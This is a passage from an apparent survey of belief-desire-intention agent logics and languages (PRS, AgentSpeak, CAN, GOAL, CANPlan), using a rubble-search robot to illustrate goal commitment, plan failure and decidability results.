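They therefore prove another theorem, that a single-minded agent also comes to believe it has succeeded if it does only what it intends, one basic action at a time, and keeps its beliefs about the outcome along the way. They expect this of an agent in a world without surprises, but a collapsed building can surprise an agent. The new theorem includes action among its premises, but the last step of its proof reuses the earlier theorem and therefore still depends on the axiom against endless deferral.

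That axiom also conflicts with the robot's intention to keep its battery charge above zero. The intention should last as long as the robot does, but the axiom requires the robot to drop it at some time. Rao and Georgeff suggest restricting the axiom to intentions to act, which would limit the theorem to those intentions as well.

Branching time does better with an older puzzle, which Drew McDermott described in 1982. A rescuer intends to save Little Nell, who is in mortal danger. The rescuer is confident in the plan, concludes that she will be safe, and so drops the intention as unnecessary. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the intention implies only a belief that she *can* be saved. She dies on other branches, so the rescuer still has a reason to act.

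### Versions built on action and choice

Meyer and colleagues describe two later families of BDI logic that start from actions and choices. KARO, named after knowledge, ability, result and opportunity, extends dynamic logic, in which `[a]p` means that p holds after action a. An agent *can* achieve p by doing a if it knows that it has the ability and the opportunity to do a with that result. A goal is something the agent desires that is not yet true and that some finite sequence of its actions would bring about. Committing is itself an action, which adds a plan to the agent's agenda, and uncommitting removes it. A robot that has committed to the route 1, 4, 7, 8, 9 can uncommit only once it no longer knows that the route can lead to its goal. A program can check this form of persistence in the present state, without referring to an infinite future.

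STIT ("seeing to it that") logics describe what an agent's present choice guarantees, whatever other agents choose at the same time. Semmling and Wansing added belief, desire and intention to such a logic in 2008, making as few assumptions as possible. Their agent cannot intend both p and not-p, but it can intend p, intend that p imply q, and intend not-q, so three intentions can clash even though no two of them do. In Broersen's version, a choice takes effect in the next state, and the robot does something knowingly if it knows that it is seeing to it. The robot may knowingly free the person's leg and unknowingly bring down a shelf in the same movement.

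### What a computer can decide

The 1991 paper left open whether its axioms were complete, that is, whether they suffice to prove every formula true in all its models. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) complained that theories of these agents and working systems had developed with "little or no connection". A theory is more useful to a designer if a computer can answer questions in it. One such question is whether any agent could meet a specification or whether the specification contradicts itself (satisfiability). Another is whether a particular design meets the specification (model checking).

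Rao and Georgeff (1998), in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, gave complete axioms for a family of BDI logics and procedures for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. The procedures use tableaux, which break a formula into its parts and try to build a model from them. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. Adding belief, goal and intention does not make the problem more complex than it is for the underlying temporal logic. Even for CTL, a restricted form of CTL*, deciding satisfiability still takes exponential time in the worst case.

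BDI logics are computationally hard even without time, as Dziubiński (2021) reviews in *Modal context restriction for multiagent BDI logics*. For a single agent, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Axioms linking the attitudes, such as those for realism, do not change this. But once a group can have common beliefs (everybody believes p, everybody believes that everybody believes p, and so on), the problem becomes at least as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time, even for formulas that nest attitudes only two deep. Dziubiński brings the problem down to NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, by restricting which operators may occur inside which and limiting the depth of nesting.

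*On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) gives a model-checking algorithm for agents that may run indefinitely. Rao and Georgeff's earlier algorithm ran in polynomial time, but it required every world to have a finite number of time points, so it could not handle a robot with no fixed stopping time. La Torre and Parlato describe each world by a finite diagram of states and transitions, which unrolls into an infinite tree. They use finite automata to record which worlds the agent considers possible, desires or intends after each sequence of events. Their algorithm runs the diagrams and automata in step and labels each combined state with the parts of the formula that are true there. To evaluate a belief, it looks up the corresponding states in all the worlds the agent considers possible.

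Model checking for CTL* stays PSPACE-complete when the three BDI operators are added. Model checking for plain CTL takes polynomial time, but adding even one of the operators makes it PSPACE-complete. The proof for CTL uses a separate world to store the value of each variable in a logic problem, and a belief formula to read all the values at once.

The method is slow because its running time grows exponentially with the number of worlds. If the robot has nine worlds, one for each square where the person might be, and each world has 81 combinations of square and charge, the bound on the number of combined states is 9 × 81⁹, more than a billion billion, before counting the automata. The true number is far smaller here because the robot is on the same square with the same charge in every world, but the reduction would be smaller in a model whose worlds differ more.

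La Torre and Parlato built a prototype for the CTL version and tried it on small variants of one example, a household robot that fetches beer and answers the door. In their model, whenever the robot believes there is beer in the refrigerator, it is possible but not inevitable that it will bring some back. Each check took less than a second.

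## Goals as events that trigger plans

A BDI logic describes how an agent should behave, but the agent cannot use it directly to decide its next move. Rao and Georgeff point out that a theorem prover may take arbitrarily long to answer a question, and the world keeps changing while it runs. Implemented BDI systems instead give the agent a library of prewritten plans, from which it selects in response to events such as the arrival of a new goal.

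### The Procedural Reasoning System

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) is an early and influential example. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) used it to control a mobile robot named Flakey. They imagined Flakey as an astronaut's assistant that is fetching a wrench when a warning light signals a fault in one of the space station's jets. The robot should stop, deal with the fault and go back for the wrench. Most planners of the time worked out a whole course of action before moving and could not switch to a more urgent goal halfway through.

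PRS keeps a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a plan library and a stack of plans in progress, which serve as the agent's intentions. Each plan has a condition for when it is useful and a body that consists mostly of subgoals. To reach another room, for example, the robot Flakey plans a route, leaves the room it is in and follows the route. The interpreter looks for a way to leave the room only when Flakey reaches that step, so plans stay partial in the way Bratman described. PRS also uses plans to choose between competing plans or decide how much longer to deliberate. In trials, Flakey found its way through corridors to a target room, and interrupted its task to diagnose a jet fault that a person had simulated from a keyboard.

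A goal in PRS is a condition on an interval of time. The goal `(!p)` requires p to be true at the end, `(?p)` tests whether p is true at the start, and `(#p)` requires p to stay true throughout. The search robot's two goals would be written `(!found)` and `(#¬flat)`.

### The interpreter loop

In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff connected systems like PRS to their logic through an abstract interpreter that repeats seven steps:

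1. Read the queue of events and list the options they open up.
2. Choose some of these options.
3. Add the chosen options to the intentions.
4. Perform an action, if an intention calls for one now.
5. Collect new events from outside.
6. Drop goals and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop goals and intentions that have become impossible.

This loop follows the theory closely, but no computer could run it as it stands, because it assumes the agent has worked out every consequence of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff therefore made three simplifications.

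The agent stores only beliefs about the present, as plain facts without "or" or "if". The search robot can record that it has searched square 6, but not that the person is on square 7, 8 or 9, which the possible-worlds model could express easily. It can only list those squares as unsearched, and the programmer has to write plans that use the list sensibly.

The second simplification replaces reasoning about possible futures with the plan library. The agent considers only courses of action for which the programmer has written a plan. Finally, an intention becomes a stack of plans instead of a set of worlds. Each plan in the stack serves a subgoal of the plan below it.

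Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system built this way, OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The plans covered only the most fuel-efficient of the many trajectories an aircraft could follow to meet its arrival time. The agent that set the landing order kept that order until all the aircraft had landed or the agent no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make the agent recalculate the order, although classical decision theory would have required it to.

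### AgentSpeak(L)

In 1996, Rao reduced PRS to a small abstract language, AgentSpeak(L). A later interpreter, Jason, extended it into a practical programming language, which Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, describe along with the original. An AgentSpeak program consists of initial beliefs and plans, and every plan has the same form:

`triggering event : context <- body.`

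The triggering event is the addition (`+`) or deletion (`-`) of a belief or goal. The context lists what the agent must believe to use the plan, and the body is a sequence of actions and subgoals. `!g` is a goal to achieve g, and `?g` is a goal to test whether the agent believes g. AgentSpeak has no counterpart to PRS's `#`.

Here are three plans for the search robot. The action `go(S)` drives the robot to square S by the shortest route and fails if something blocks it. The robot gains the belief `found` when it enters the person's square.

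```
P1  +!found   : charge(C) & C < 5   <- !charged; !found.
P2  +!found   : charge(C) & C >= 5  <- go(7); go(8); go(9).
P3  +!charged : true                <- go(1).
```

In each cycle, the interpreter picks an event and finds the *relevant* plans, those whose trigger matches the event. It then selects one of the *applicable* plans, the relevant plans whose context is true. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If it came from a subgoal, the plan goes on top of the intention that posted the subgoal. The interpreter then carries out one step of one intention.

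Suppose the robot is on square 4 with three units of charge and the bottom row still to search. The person is on square 9, and rubble blocks the way there from 8. The operator now gives the robot the goal `!found`:

| Cycle | Event | Stack, top first | Step | Square, charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+!found` | P1 | post `!charged` | 4, 3 |
| 2 | `+!charged` | P3, P1 | `go(1)` | 1, 8 |
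| 3 | none | P1 | post `!found` | 1, 8 |
| 4 | `+!found` | P2, P1 | `go(7)` | 7, 6 |
| 5 | none | P2, P1 | `go(8)` | 8, 5 |
| 6 | none | P2, P1 | `go(9)` fails | 8, 5 |

P3 leaves the stack after cycle 2 because its body is finished. The goal `!found` triggers P1 the first time and P2 the second time because the charge changes in between. The robot's new beliefs about its position and charge also produce events, but the table omits these events because no plan responds to them.

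After cycle 6, Jason suspends the intention and posts the event `-!found`. It would do the same if a test had failed or if no plan had been applicable. Rao's syntax allowed these "goal deletion" events but gave them no meaning, and Jason uses them to signal failure. Since none of the three plans handles `-!found`, Jason discards the whole intention, unless the programmer has configured Jason to post the original goal again.

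### Lucky successes and failed plans

The robot now stands beside the rubble with five units of charge and nothing to do, although it could still reach the person through squares 5 and 6. The goal existed only as an event and the stack of plans it triggered, so when the plan failed, the robot no longer had the goal.

Treating a goal as an event also means that the interpreter can misjudge whether the goal has been achieved. If a human crew reaches the person while the robot is on square 7 and radios the news, the robot adds the belief `found`. No plan responds to that belief, so the robot drives on to square 8 and tries to reach 9. The interpreter uses the word `found` in `!found` only to match plans, and never checks it against the robot's beliefs. Rao and Georgeff's abstract loop would have dropped the goal at step 6, but AgentSpeak(L) has no such step. Conversely, if the way to 9 is clear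 but a faulty sensor misses the person, P2 runs to its end and the interpreter treats the goal as achieved.

### Recovering goals through plan patterns

Some other languages solve these problems by storing goals separately from plans. Hübner and colleagues argue that AgentSpeak does not need this, because a programmer can get the same behaviour by adding a few standard plans. They call these additions plan patterns. Applied to P1 and P2, their pattern for open-minded commitment gives the following program, where `sealed_off` means that the person is out of reach and `ordered` that the operator still wants the search:

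```
1  +!found     : found               <- true.
2  +!found     : charge(C) & C < 5   <- !charged; !found; ?found.
3  +!found     : charge(C) & C >= 5  <- go(7); go(8); go(9); ?found.
4  +!found     : true                <- !found.
5  -!found     : true                <- !found.
6  +found      : true                <- .dropGoal(found, true).
7  +sealed_off : true                <- .dropGoal(found, false).
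8  -ordered    : true                <- .dropGoal(found, true).
```

Three of the changes tie the goal to the robot's beliefs. Line 1 does nothing if the robot already believes it has found the person. The test `?found` at the end of lines 2 and 3 makes a plan fail if it finishes without success. Line 6 ends the search as soon as the robot learns that somebody has found the person, so the crew's radio message now stops it.

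Line 5 posts the goal again after each plan failure, so a plan can fail without the goal failing. Line 4 posts the goal again when no other plan is applicable. With only lines 1 to 6, the robot is blindly committed in Rao and Georgeff's sense, because only success can end its goal. Adding line 7 makes the robot single-minded, and adding both lines 7 and 8 makes it open-minded.

When the robot tries again, it may repeat the plan that just failed. Beside the rubble, it still has five units of charge, so line 3 applies again. It drives back to 7, returns to 8 and fails again, now with three units. Line 2 then applies, so the robot goes to the charger and the whole trip starts over. Hübner and colleagues warn of such loops and offer another pattern that marks each plan as used, so that the robot tries it only once for each goal. If the library also contained a plan for going round through 5 and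 6, the robot would then try that plan.

The second argument of `.dropGoal` determines what happens to the plan that needed the goal. With `false`, that plan fails too, while with `true` it continues as if the goal had been achieved. Line 8 uses `true`. Suppose a larger plan is to find a person and then report their position. If the operator recalls the robot during the search, it will still go on to report the position of someone it has not found. Using `true` better suits one of the paper's examples, a museum robot that patrols at night. The patrol has no end state, so the goal counts as a success at dawn.

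The museum robot also has a pattern for keeping its battery charged. It deletes the belief `battery_charged` when the level falls below 20%, which triggers a goal to restore the belief, and adds it back at 100%. Because the pattern responds only after the belief is deleted, the threshold must leave enough charge to pursue the goal. If the search robot deleted `charged` only when its battery was flat, it would adopt the goal too late to act on it.

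Programmers name a pattern and put their ordinary plans inside it, and a pre-processor expands the result into AgentSpeak, so they do not have to write these extra lines by hand. The 2006 patterns did not cover goals with two conditions that must hold at the same time, such as having found the person and being back at the charger. Hübner and colleagues left such goals for later work.

### How often to reconsider

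The patterns let a programmer specify when the robot may drop a goal, but not how often it should consider whether something else would be better. Kinny and Georgeff studied this question in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity, in several kinds of world. Their results supported commitment as a way to reduce deliberation.

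In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could choose between different kinds of tasks. She combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent needs to move one unit of distance.

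The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was largest at middling rates and statistically significant at all but the slowest and the fastest. When the world changes slowly, new options are rare and the agent usually has time to consider them, so it gains little by ignoring them. As the world speeds up, time spent deliberating does more harm, but so does missing an opportunity, because the agent completes fewer of its tasks and each one counts for more. At the fastest rate, both agents scored very badly. Beyond a certain point, making an agent even more or less committed did not change its score.

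These agents kept the same policy throughout a trial. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent choose at each step between acting and deliberating. The agent treats deliberation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in its next move minus what it loses by spending time thinking, and it deliberates only if this is better than carrying on. In Tileworld, their agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. However, the method assumes that the probabilities of various changes in the agent's world stay the same and that the agent knows them, which a robot in a collapsed building seldom would.

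### Reactions that belong to a goal

Many AgentSpeak plans respond to a belief instead of a goal. In one of Rao's examples, a cleaning robot that notices waste at its location picks it up and takes it to the bin. The plan is meant to keep the place clean, but that goal appears nowhere in the program, so the robot would pick up waste even if nobody wanted it to clean. The issue goes back to PRS, where Georgeff and Lansky noted that the robot Flakey's reactions to obstacles served an implicit goal of staying safe.

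Ricci, Bordini and colleagues (2018), in *AgentSpeak(ER)*, therefore require every reaction to sit inside a plan for some goal. They also let the programmer state when the goal has been achieved, after the symbol `<:`. A search that starts from the charger could look like this:

```
+!found <: found {
    <- go(7); go(8); go(9).
    +charge(C) : C < 5  <- go(1).
}
```

The second line inside the braces is active only while the robot is pursuing `found`. When the charge falls to four units, the robot interrupts its sweep, drives to the charger and then resumes where it left off. Four units are just enough, since no square is more than four moves from the charger.

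*Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, by Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (the full version of an abstract published in 2020), gives general algorithms for this design. At the start of every cycle, the interpreter drops each goal whose condition has become true, along with all the plans stacked above it, before it handles an event. So if the robot finds the person on square 9 with four units of charge left, it stops there instead of going to recharge. The interpreter also passes each change of belief to every intention with a matching reaction. This is a drawback for shared needs such as power, because two goals with the same charging rule would each send the robot to the charger.

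To test the design, Bordini and colleagues extended Jason and a second AgentSpeak platform, ASTRA. In the Jason test, one agent invited bids for a task from eleven others and awarded a contract once all had answered or four seconds had passed. The time needed grew linearly with the number of simultaneous auctions, and the extended version was faster than ordinary Jason. The ordinary agent wasted time checking its plans for handling bids before it had finished sending the invitations, whereas the extended agent considered those plans only while collecting bids. The extended ASTRA was also faster. Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that the speed-up in Jason may be specific to this application, and they consider the explicit link between a reaction and its goal more important.

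The new design may still have one of P2's problems. The algorithm does not specify what happens when a plan finishes its last step and its goal condition is still false. Bordini and colleagues write that, in practice, the interpreter removes the finished plan. If it does so here, a robot that reaches square 9 and fails to detect the person will stop searching, even though its program defines success as finding the person.

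## Goals as states to be reached

AgentSpeak programmers can add standard plans that make an agent behave as though it stored its goals, but the interpreter still has no record of what a goal is meant to achieve. From about 2000, researchers built such a record into agent languages. In 2002, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues argued in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that an agent needs this record to check whether it has achieved a goal, whether the goal has become impossible, and whether two goals interfere.

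They wanted to keep the plan library too, because it lets an agent act without long deliberation. The library also ties goals to abilities. If a description were enough, an agent could adopt "it is not raining" as a goal, but requiring a plan for every goal prevents it from adopting goals it has no means of pursuing.

*Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals* (Khan, 2007) shows that purely procedural goals can make a lot of work for a programmer. In the language 3APL, for example, a goal is a program, and rules replace one program with another. If a robot's goal is `go(7); go(8); go(9)` and it should stop as soon as anybody finds the person it is looking for, the programmer needs one rule that cancels the whole plan, another that cancels `go(8); go(9)`, and another for `go(9)` alone, because the news may arrive before any step. Declarative goals also make it easier to delegate,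 since a robot can ask a human crew to free the person without first working out how to do it.

### Five properties and one construct

By comparing Rao and Georgeff's theory, a logic by van Linder and colleagues, and an earlier programming language called GOAL, Winikoff and colleagues arrived at five properties that a rational agent's goals should have:

- **Persistent**: the agent drops a goal only when it has achieved it or has a good reason to give up.
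- **Unachieved**: the agent drops a goal as soon as the desired condition is true, even in the middle of a plan. If the condition is true from the start, the goal succeeds without any action.
- **Possible**: the agent drops a goal as failed when a stated failure condition becomes true. By default, this condition is that the goal has become impossible.
- **Consistent**: the agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time.
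- **Known**: the agent knows which goals it has, since otherwise it could not reason about how they affect one another.

A list of current goals is enough to make them known, and consistency requires a comparison between goals. The other three properties concern the pursuit of a single goal, and Winikoff and colleagues built them into one construct:

`Goal(s, P, f)`

This means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". Both `s` and `f` are conditions on the agent's beliefs, and they must never be true together. `P` is a set of plans, each with a guard that says when the agent may use it. The agent executes the construct as follows:

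1. If `s` or `f` is already true, the agent does nothing. The goal has succeeded or failed.
2. Otherwise, the agent starts a plan from `P` whose guard is true. If `s` or `f` becomes true along the way, it abandons the rest of the plan and stops.
3. If `s` or `f` becomes true only with the plan's last step, the agent stops there.
4. If the attempt ends and neither `s` nor `f` is true, the agent starts again with all of `P`, from wherever it now is.

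If a plan fails, the agent first tries any other plan in `P` whose guard is true. The attempt ends when a plan runs to completion or no usable plan is left, and the restart rule is the same in both cases. So whether a plan succeeds or fails does not determine whether the goal has succeeded. The agent pursues the goal until `s` or `f` becomes true, or forever if neither does.

The choice of `f` also determines which of Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies the agent follows. The agent is blindly committed if `f` is never true, single-minded if `f` is true when the goal cannot be reached, and open-minded if `f` is also true when the operator issues a recall.

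Winikoff and colleagues defined the construct precisely in a small language called CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation). They gave CAN an operational semantics and translated that semantics into a prototype interpreter. Whenever an agent starts a goal, the interpreter adds `s` and `f` to a list of conditions to watch, and it checks this list before taking any other step. Goals can contain other goals. For example, a robot searching for a person may need to drive to its charger as part of the search. If it learns on the way that somebody has found the person, the interpreter ends the search and discards the charging goal inside it.

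### The hungry cat

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the construct with a cat that knows there is food on a table. Its goal is

`Goal(atfood, findfood, nofood)`

Here `atfood` means the cat is at a place with food, and `nofood` means there is no food anywhere. Under the plans in `findfood`, the cat surveys its surroundings, plans a path to the food and follows it.

The cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once it is on the chair, a person moves the chair away from the table, so the next jump is impossible and the plan fails. Neither `atfood` nor `nofood` is true, so the cat tries again from the chair. It notices a shelf within reach and plans to go along it to the table. When it lands on the shelf, it finds that somebody has left food there. `atfood` is now true, so the cat abandons the rest of the path and eats.

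In another version, the person moves the food instead of the chair. The cat completes its original plan but finds the table empty. It keeps looking for food as long as it believes there is some to find, whereas an agent that equated finishing a plan with achieving a goal would stop at the table.

The failure condition needs careful wording because many agent languages treat whatever an agent does not believe as false. In such a language, a cat that had not yet looked around would have no belief about food anywhere, so `nofood` would be true and the goal would fail at once. The cat in the story avoids this because it knows about the food on the table from the start.

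### The search robot's goal in CAN

The search robot is again on square 4 with three units of charge, with the person on square 9 and rubble between 8 and 9. With the same `go` action as in the AgentSpeak program, its goal could look like this:

```
Goal( found,
      { charge < 5  : go(1),
        charge >= 5 : go(7); go(8); go(9),
        charge >= 5 : go(5); go(6); go(9) },
      sealed_off )
```

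When the robot is back on the charger, two of the plans have true guards, and CAN leaves the choice between them open. Suppose the robot picks the sweep along the bottom row:

| What happens | Square, charge afterwards | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| `go(1)` succeeds and its plan is finished | 1, 8 | starts again with all three plans |
| `go(7)` and `go(8)` succeed, `go(9)` fails | 8, 5 | tries the remaining plan whose guard is true |
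| `go(5)`, `go(6)` and `go(9)` succeed | 9, 2 | stops, because `found` is true |

The basic AgentSpeak robot lost its goal beside the rubble, but this one still has a reason to try the other route.

But persistence can do harm. Suppose the robot reaches square 9 with two units of charge, but a faulty sensor misses the person. Neither `found` nor `sealed_off` is true, so the robot starts again. Its only permitted plan is now `go(1)`, which takes four moves, so the battery runs flat halfway to the charger. `Goal(s, P, f)` specifies what the robot should reach, but not what it must preserve on the way. Adding `flat` to the failure condition would not help, because the goal would fail only once the battery was empty. The programmer has to write better guards or give the robot a separate goal of looking after its battery.

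### When an agent retries too much

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), describe another way CAN's restart rule can go wrong. A thirsty agent adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has sold out of soda and still has bottled water. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for more soda, while an AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst altogether. A sensible agent would drop the subgoal of buying soda but keep the goal of quenching its thirst.

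Sardina and Padgham's revised language, CANPLAN2, restarts a goal only if the agent has a plan for it that it can begin now. Otherwise the goal is blocked, and the agent may look for another way to achieve the higher goal that the blocked one served. It does so only after running out of alternatives at lower levels of the goal hierarchy, so it keeps as much of its progress as possible. If the shop has no water either, and nothing else would quench its thirst, the agent waits. Sardina and Padgham call this "flexible single-minded" commitment.

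The repair relies on informative guards. If the guard on the agent's plan for buying soda is always true but the plan never works, the agent will keep returning to it. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this and assume that a true guard gives the agent good reason to expect the plan to succeed.

They also found that a CAN agent could go on pursuing a goal it had already achieved. A CANPLAN2 agent reviews all its active goals at the end of every cycle and drops those whose success or failure condition it believes to be true. They proved that an agent that starts with no such goals never begins a later cycle with one.

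### GOAL: a language with a goal base

CAN attaches a description of success to a set of plans. With GOAL (Goal-Oriented Agent Language), de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, took a more radical approach and left out plans. A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base, which are two sets of formulas in the same simple logic. The beliefs describe how things are, and the goals describe how things should be at some time. The belief base must be consistent, and each formula γ in the goal base must meet three constraints:

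- The agent's beliefs do not entail γ.
- γ does not contradict itself.
- If γ logically implies another formula that meets the first two constraints, that formula is in the goal base too.

Suppose the robot should find the person and be back at the charger, written `found ∧ at1`. AgentSpeak's plan patterns did not cover such goals, but in GOAL the programmer can write the conjunction directly. While the robot is on square 4 and has not found the person, it also has `found` and `at1` as separate goals, because the conjunction implies both. If it stands on the charger before finding the person, it believes `at1`, so `at1` is not a goal, but the conjunction still is, which gives the robot a reason to come back later.

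Write `B φ` for "the agent believes φ" and `G φ` for "φ is one of the agent's goals". (This `G` has nothing to do with the temporal operator "always".) The three constraints correspond to three axioms:

```
B φ → ¬G φ
¬G false
¬B ψ → (G φ → G ψ)     provided that φ → ψ is a logical truth
```

Under the first axiom, an agent never has a goal φ that it believes it has achieved. Cohen and Levesque required the agent to believe that φ is false, but this axiom requires only that it not believe φ is true, the weaker condition that Herzig and Longin later adopted. The second axiom excludes self-contradictory goals. Under the third, the logical consequences of a goal are also goals, unless the agent already believes them.

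The restriction to logical truths prevents unwanted side effects from becoming goals. For example, a dental patient wants her tooth pulled and firmly believes that if it is pulled, she will feel pain. This conditional is not a logical truth, so pain does not become her goal.

### At home and at the movies

An agent may have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies on the same evening. In most logics of belief, an agent that believes p and believes q also believes "p and q". If goals worked the same way, the agent would have the goal of being in both places at once, which it does not intend.

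In GOAL, an agent whose only goals are `home` and `movies` does not have `home ∧ movies` as a goal, because GOAL derives consequences from one formula at a time and neither goal alone entails the conjunction. For the same reason, an agent can have both φ and ¬φ as goals, as long as it believes neither. Combining them would make a contradiction a goal, which the axiom `¬G false` forbids.

The goal operator also lacks a law that holds for Rao and Georgeff's goals, by which an agent with the goals p and "if p then q" has the goal q. This affects how a programmer should write a goal. Suppose the robot should report to its human operator once it has found the person. At the start, the robot believes that it has not found anyone, so it also believes the implication `found → reported`, which is true whenever `found` is false. In GOAL, an agent cannot have as a goal something it already believes,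 so the programmer should write `found ∧ reported` instead.

### Choosing actions without plans

A GOAL program is a set of conditional actions, each of which tells the agent what it may do in a certain state of mind. Here are three for the search robot:

```
G found ∧ B low                → do(step_home)
G found ∧ B ¬low               → do(step_search)
G (found ∧ at1) ∧ B found      → do(step_home)
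```

`low` means the charge is below five. `step_home` moves the robot one square towards the charger, and `step_search` moves it one square towards the nearest square it has not searched. From square 4 with three units, the robot first goes home to recharge. If there is no rubble, it then searches squares 7, 8 and 9, and has four units left when it finds the person. Now `found` is no longer a goal, but `found ∧ at1` still is, so the last rule takes the robot back to the charger.

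A GOAL program is easy to analyse, and the language has its own proof system. But the programmer has to express everything as single steps, and Winikoff and colleagues object that GOAL has no way to write a sequence of actions as a plan. Khan adds that the language makes little use of its declarative goals, since they serve only to select actions.

GOAL agents are blindly committed by default, but a programmer can write conditional actions that drop a goal. De Boer and colleagues consider this enough to override the default. Khan doubts it, because the formulas in these conditions describe only single states, and a condition such as "the person can never be reached" is about the future. A programmer could still use a belief like `sealed_off`, as in CAN, but would have to write the rules by which the robot comes to believe it.

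Later languages combined the two approaches. Dribble took its goals from GOAL and its plans from 3APL, but let an agent carry out only one plan at a time. An extension of 3APL then allowed several plans at once and recorded which goal each plan was for, so that the agent could drop a plan along with its goal.

### Must an agent's goals be consistent?

De Boer and colleagues allow an agent to have conflicting goals because it does not have to achieve them all at once. For example, someone can go to the movies and then go home. Winikoff and colleagues, like Rao and Georgeff, require an agent's goals to be consistent. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a cat that wants to eat the food on the table and the food on the shelf at the same time. The cat should notice the conflict and choose the more important goal. Otherwise it might step towards the table, then towards the shelf, and reach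 neither.

Much of this disagreement comes from the notation. Khan points out that GOAL needs inconsistent goal bases only because its formulas leave out time. The goals `home` and `¬home` contradict each other as descriptions of one state. With the temporal operator `F` ("eventually"), they become

`F home ∧ F ¬home`

and a single evening can satisfy both. Temporal logic also gives the right result for the original example. An evening at the movies followed by a night at home satisfies `F home ∧ F movies`, but not `F (home ∧ movies)`.

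The rule in CAN concerns goals that an agent pursues at the same time, whereas GOAL's goal base may include goals for later. Khan observes that even in languages that allow inconsistent goal bases, the goals an agent has adopted as intentions are still expected to be consistent. An agent that stores conflicting goals therefore still needs a way to decide which to pursue now.

Storing conflicting goals also creates a logical problem, because in classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction. If GOAL drew conclusions from the whole goal base together, an agent with the goals `home` and `¬home` would have every formula as a goal. GOAL avoids this by deriving consequences from one formula at a time, but the agent then cannot combine goals that belong together.

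An agent's plans can conflict with its goals even when the goals are consistent with each other. A Dribble agent, for example, can carry out a plan that makes one of its own goals unachievable, because the language stores goals and plans separately. When Khan wrote the survey, he knew of no BDI language with both kinds of goal that prevented this.

### Planning before acting

An agent that chooses plans one step at a time can reach a dead end. Suppose the search robot has two plans for the task `sweep`, neither with a guard on its charge:

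```
sweep : true <- go(7); go(8); go(9)
sweep : true <- go(1); go(7); go(8); go(9)
```

The robot is on square 4 with three units of charge. It may make a trip only if the trip ends at the charger or leaves it with some charge. If it picks the plan without `go(1)`, it arrives on square 8 with one unit left. It can then reach neither square 9 nor the charger, and no restart rule can undo the moves it has made.

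CANPlan, an extension of CAN from 2006, adds the construct `Plan(P)` for such cases. Before taking a step, the agent searches for a complete way to carry out P. It uses hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until only basic actions remain. The plan library already describes how to break tasks down, so the planner can reuse it. The programmer only has to add a description of when the agent can perform each action and which facts the action makes true or false.

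With `Plan(!sweep)`, the robot first tries the shorter plan in its model of the world and finds that it cannot get from square 8 to square 9. It backtracks and tries the plan that starts with `go(1)`, which would bring it to square 9 with four units left. It moves only after finding this plan. The programmer no longer has to work out the right guard for every plan.

`Plan` can also go inside `Goal`. Khan discusses this combination:

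`Goal(s, Plan(Goal(s, P, f)), f)`

The inner goal lets the planner stop once `s` becomes true, which avoids unnecessary steps. `Plan` ensures that the whole course of action is feasible, as far as the agent knows. The outer goal makes the agent replan if something unexpected spoils the plan. This would suit the cat, which knows where the food is and can predict that a jump onto the table will take it there. The robot does not know where the person is, so it cannot predict which move will make `found` true. It can only plan a feasible sweep, with `Goal(found, Plan(!sweep), sealed_off)`, and check along the way whether it has succeeded.

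In Sardina and Padgham's revised version, the planning goal fails immediately if no complete course of action exists. The agent can then try another way to achieve some higher goal.

Planning takes time, during which the world may change. Under CANPlan's formal rules, the agent must confirm before every step that it can still complete the task, which may require a new search each time. An implementation can reduce this work by planning once and following the plan until something goes wrong, but the agent may then notice a problem later than it would by checking every step. The programmer therefore decides where to use `Plan`, and the agent picks plans in the ordinary way everywhere else. Looking ahead is most useful when a wrong step would use up something scarce, such as the robot's battery, or could not be undone.

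The planner is also limited to the plans in its library. If the robot discovers rubble between 8 and 9, and no library plan goes through 5 and 6, it cannot find the detour. A planner that works from the action descriptions alone could find it, but would have to search through far more combinations, so designers of agent languages have generally avoided such planners. As a compromise, an agent written in AgentSpeak(PL) calls such a planner only when the library has no suitable plan, then stores the result as a new plan with its own condition of use.

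Some designs require even more computation. Khan describes a language by Sardina and Shapiro in which the agent ranks its goals by importance and looks for the strategy that best respects this ranking. To find it, the agent has to compare all the strategies its program allows. Khan reports that nobody knew whether there was a practical way to do this.

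## Types of goal, their life cycle and conflicts between them

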